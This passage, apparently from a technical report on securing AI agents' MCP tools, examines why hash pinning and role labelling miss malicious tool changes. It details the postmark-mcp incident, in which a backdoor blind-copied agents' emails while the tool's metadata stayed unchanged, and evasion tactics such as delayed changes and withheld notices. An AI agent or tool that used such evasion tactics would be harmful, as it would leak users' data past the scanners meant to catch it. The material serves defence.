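| The tool can open any site, and the developer updates the description | `c02f` | Yes | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| The developer adds a full stop to the description | `91da` | Yes | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| The tool can open any site, but the developer leaves the description alone | `4b7e` | No | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

Once `fetch_url` can open any site, it is a sink, even if the developer doesn't update its description. But if the metadata doesn't change, the hash doesn't either, so the scanner still counts one untrusted source, one private-data tool and no sinks, and reports 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 paths. Pinning the hash also misses a new access token or a new labeller, because neither changes the tool's metadata.

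Some alarms occur when nobody has edited the tool description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared a scanner's saved hashes with current descriptions and at first found 781 mismatches. In 34 of them the text was the same, but the scanner had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the comparison had not. According to the PyPI documentation for another scanner, mcpsafe, a description on a Cloudflare server grew between two calls, probably because the network had cut the text short the first time.

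A pin can also miss changes if it covers too little of a tool's definition. In a small experiment in jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a hash of only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight changes. *mcpseal*, a program on PyPI, hashes each tool's name, description and input schema, and blocks the tool if the description or schema changes. A role labeller that uses annotations or output schemas should probably hash those too, though this would raise more alarms about harmless changes.

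### A tool that changes after its first run

Agent Scan comes with a deliberately vulnerable demo server, and Snyk's guide on GitHub explains how to scan it. The server's `multiply` tool changes after its first run. A single scan before the change records only the original tool and can't produce W003, because the scanner has no earlier hash to compare it with. If the scan counts as the first run, the user's agent gets the changed tool after the scanner has recorded the original.

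Agent Scan can check each server several times per scan, although the default is once. Repeated checks can catch a change to a tool's description only if the server has made it by the last check. A malicious server could wait until a certain date, or until an agent had called the tool 50 times, and a scanner that only retrieves descriptions would never make those calls. Companies can run Agent Scan in the background at regular intervals, which limits how long a changed description goes unnoticed.

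### The postmark-mcp incident

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark was not involved and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages. According to Koi, an impostor had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository.

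Koi counted 15 harmless versions of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied emails to the developer's own address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The tool therefore turned malicious within two days, although Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first. How widely it spread is uncertain. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, while The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total.

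The theft almost certainly left the metadata unchanged. Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, in which the `sendEmail` tool has a name and eight parameters, such as the recipient and subject, but no description. The blind-copy address is in the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, not in the metadata. Koi reports that nothing else changed in 1.0.16. Snyk compared 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found only two notable differences, the blind-copy address and a reply-to line next to it. W003 would therefore not have appeared. Snyk still recommended mcp-scan to readers, but acknowledged that this attack used a backdoor in the code.

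A role labeller would have correctly called `sendEmail` a sink both before and after the change, because the tool accepts any recipient's address. The label would not have revealed the theft, because the developer needed no planted text and only had to wait for users to send emails. For an agent with `read_file` and `sendEmail`, a scanner would have counted no untrusted sources, one private-data tool and one sink in either version, giving 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 paths. But from version 1.0.16 on, the developer got a copy of any file contents the agent emailed to a colleague.

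If the original tool had been able to write only to the user's colleagues, it would not have been a sink until the developer added the extra line. The label would then have become wrong, and the metadata would not have shown the change.

#### Would testing the tool have helped?

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a tool's behaviour instead of its description. When a user approves a tool, the system saves its responses to a set of test inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the responses, ignoring details such as timestamps. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by changed tools from 15 to 9 of 16. Two changed tools passed every check because none of the saved inputs triggered the new behaviour.

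ProbeID would probably have missed the postmark-mcp theft as well. `sendEmail` returns a success message with an identifier, the recipient and the subject, but not the blind copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a theft that leaves the responses unchanged. Each test would also have sent a real email.

Koi found the backdoor because its system flagged suspicious changes in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the package as malicious from that version on. A scanner that saves version numbers can look them up in such a database, but OSV did not publish this entry until 26 September, nine days after the last release. The developer had deleted the package from npm by then, but this did not stop the copies that users had already installed.

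### How often tools change

Bharti compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, taken over 89 days in 2026 and covering 19,099 servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Chen and colleagues tested 59 tools from 16 servers repeatedly, without changing the installed version numbers.

| Study | What changed | Period | Share |
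|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | The server's description in the registry | 30 days | 3.3% of servers |
| Bharti | The server's description in the registry | 89 days | 6.9% of servers |
| Bharti | Any part of the registry entry | 30 days | 11.9% of servers |
| Kraishan | The server's description in the registry | Up to 11 months | 36.4% of servers with several versions |
| Kraishan | The host of a remote server | Up to 11 months | 4.2% of servers with several versions |
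| Chen and colleagues | The tool's responses to the same inputs | 11 weeks | 7 of 59 tools (12%) |

Kraishan's 36.4% is much higher than Bharti's figures partly because it covers a longer period and leaves out servers with only one version. If we count those as unchanged, about 15% of all servers in the registry changed their descriptions.

None of these figures measures how often tool descriptions change. The registry stores a description of each server, no longer than 100 characters, but no tool definitions, so a developer could rewrite every tool's description without touching the registry entry. When Invariant Labs launched mcp-scan, it said it was collecting data on how tool descriptions change, which might provide this rate.

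The 370 servers that moved to a different host kept their names in the registry. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The new host could run different code behind the same tool descriptions, so a scanner should record each server's host and recheck the labels when the host changes.

Keeping the same version number doesn't guarantee that a tool stays the same either. Chen and colleagues found three of their seven changes after reinstalling the same version. The installation may have fetched newer copies of other packages, or the tools may have returned new data.

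In Bharti's data, three-quarters of servers never changed their registry entry, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. In one group that Bharti followed, descriptions changed about five times as often in a server's first week as in its tenth. Among the servers in Kraishan's study that changed at all, at least half did so within a day of first appearing. A label assigned on the day of installation may therefore need rechecking very soon.

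Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that have changed most often in the past misses most changes. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. About 95% of servers had no earlier change to rank them by.

Servers also gain tools. Among the 861 servers whose registry descriptions gave a number of tools, Bharti recorded 248 increases and 17 decreases. One server went from eight tools to 27 in a day. If an agent had only the restricted `fetch_url` and `read_file`, a new mail tool would create a path to a sink. The hashes of the old tools would stay the same, so the scanner has to look for new tools as well as changed ones.

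### When a server announces a change

An MCP server can notify clients that its list of tools has changed. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a client opens a stream called `subscriptions/listen` and chooses which types of notice it wants (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server then sends `notifications/tools/list_changed` when its tools change, and the client can request the new list. Support is still patchy; for example, users of Codex CLI have to switch on the new protocol version separately for each server, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaughan, 2026).

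The notice keeps the client's list up to date but doesn't prompt the user to approve the new tools. *MCP-38* reports that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. A ReversingLabs article points out that MCP has no content hash and that clients keep no snapshot of what the user approved. Dan Graves of the security company WitnessAI calls this the protocol's biggest security gap.

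A malicious server can withhold the notice that its list of tools has changed, and an honest server has no reason to send one if only the code has changed, because the list is still the same.

A server can also use the `ttlMs` field to set how long clients may reuse a saved list, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. If the server sets this to an hour, an agent may still be using the old descriptions while a scanner labels the new ones.

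Even so, the notice could trigger a scanner to fetch the new list, compare the hashes and relabel any tools that had changed. Programs such as mcpseal could do this before the agent calls a changed tool, because they sit between the client and its servers.

### Refreshing the labels

Snyk regularly reassesses the local servers in its catalogue, and matches users' servers to the entries by signature. It gets a remote server's current tools from the server itself. Labelling every tool afresh at each scan is the main alternative to a catalogue:

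| | Snyk's catalogue of local servers | Fresh labels at every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per user, because many users share one assessment | High, because the labeller repeats its work for every user and scan |
| Delay | A label may be as old as the last assessment | Labels reflect the metadata at the time of the scan |
| Coverage | Only servers in the catalogue | Any server the scanner can start or contact |
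| Repeatability | Users who match the same entry should get the same result until the next assessment | A language model may label the same text differently each time |

Snyk does not specify how often it reassesses servers or whether a signature distinguishes between releases. If the signature did not, an assessment of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would also have applied to 1.0.16. Contacting a remote server avoids relying on an outdated catalogue entry, but the scanner receives only the tools that the server's operator chooses to list for it.

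Snyk gives the status "Discovery only" to servers it has not assessed. This status can also result from a temporary fault, such as a configuration file Snyk can't parse, a server that won't start or an analysis that takes too long. If a security team has an earlier label for such a server, it could keep that label, marked with its date, instead of treating the server as new or harmless.

Pinning lowers the cost of keeping labels current, because a labeller needs to reread only what has changed. At the prices Zhang and colleagues reported, labelling the 345 tools of the agent from the first section for one role costs about $64, so doing it daily would cost about $1,900 a month. If 3.3% of tool descriptions changed in a month, as server descriptions did in the registry, relabelling those 11 or so tools would cost about $2. It would cost more with a labeller that reads all of a server's tools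 together, since a change to one description can affect how it interprets the others.

Bharti estimates a similar saving for the whole registry. Rechecking a server only when its description's hash changes would take about 39 checks a day, compared with about 2,700 a day for reviewing every server weekly and 630 a day for reviewing every server monthly. Bharti recommends combining hash checks with a periodic review, which also covers new servers. For role labels, a periodic review that checks the code and permissions could find some of the changes that hashes miss.

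Bharti's own scanner lacked such checks, and 747 (4%) of its 18,543 current verdicts on server descriptions applied to text that was no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the developer had changed the description after the scan. In the other 379, the scanner had used a copy of the registry that was already outdated. Only 13 of the 747 verdicts had expired, so expiry dates caught few of them. Bharti has since changed the scanner to mark mismatched verdicts as stale and reject any copy of the registry more than 24 hours old.

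### What to save with a label

Someone who checks a label later needs to know what the labeller read and how it reached its answer:

| Item | Details | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A copy of the server's full tool list and its hash | The hash reveals a change, and the copy shows what changed |
| Server version | The release number and a hash of the package, or the host of a remote server | Reveals new code or a new host |
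| Labeller version | The model, its instructions, the role definitions and any score threshold | Shows whether a new label could come from a new labeller |
| Dates | When the scanner retrieved the metadata and when the labeller read it | Reveals labels based on outdated text |
| Permissions | What the user's account or token could access | Shows whether a private-data label still applies |

The saved copy of the metadata can also be used to test a new labeller. If the old and new labellers disagree about the same saved text, a change in the tool's description can't be the cause. Running each labeller several times would show how much of the disagreement is random.

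The record should also state how the program computed the hash, since handling spaces differently can cause a false alarm. One pinning program, *cc_audit/pinning.rs* on Docs.rs, saves the version of its record format and the date it first created the pins.

The release number should come from the package site, not from the server. The code that Snyk published for postmark-mcp 1.0.18 reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, and its package file gives 1.0.14. A scanner that relied on the server's number would probably have recorded 1.0.0 before and after the developer added the backdoor.
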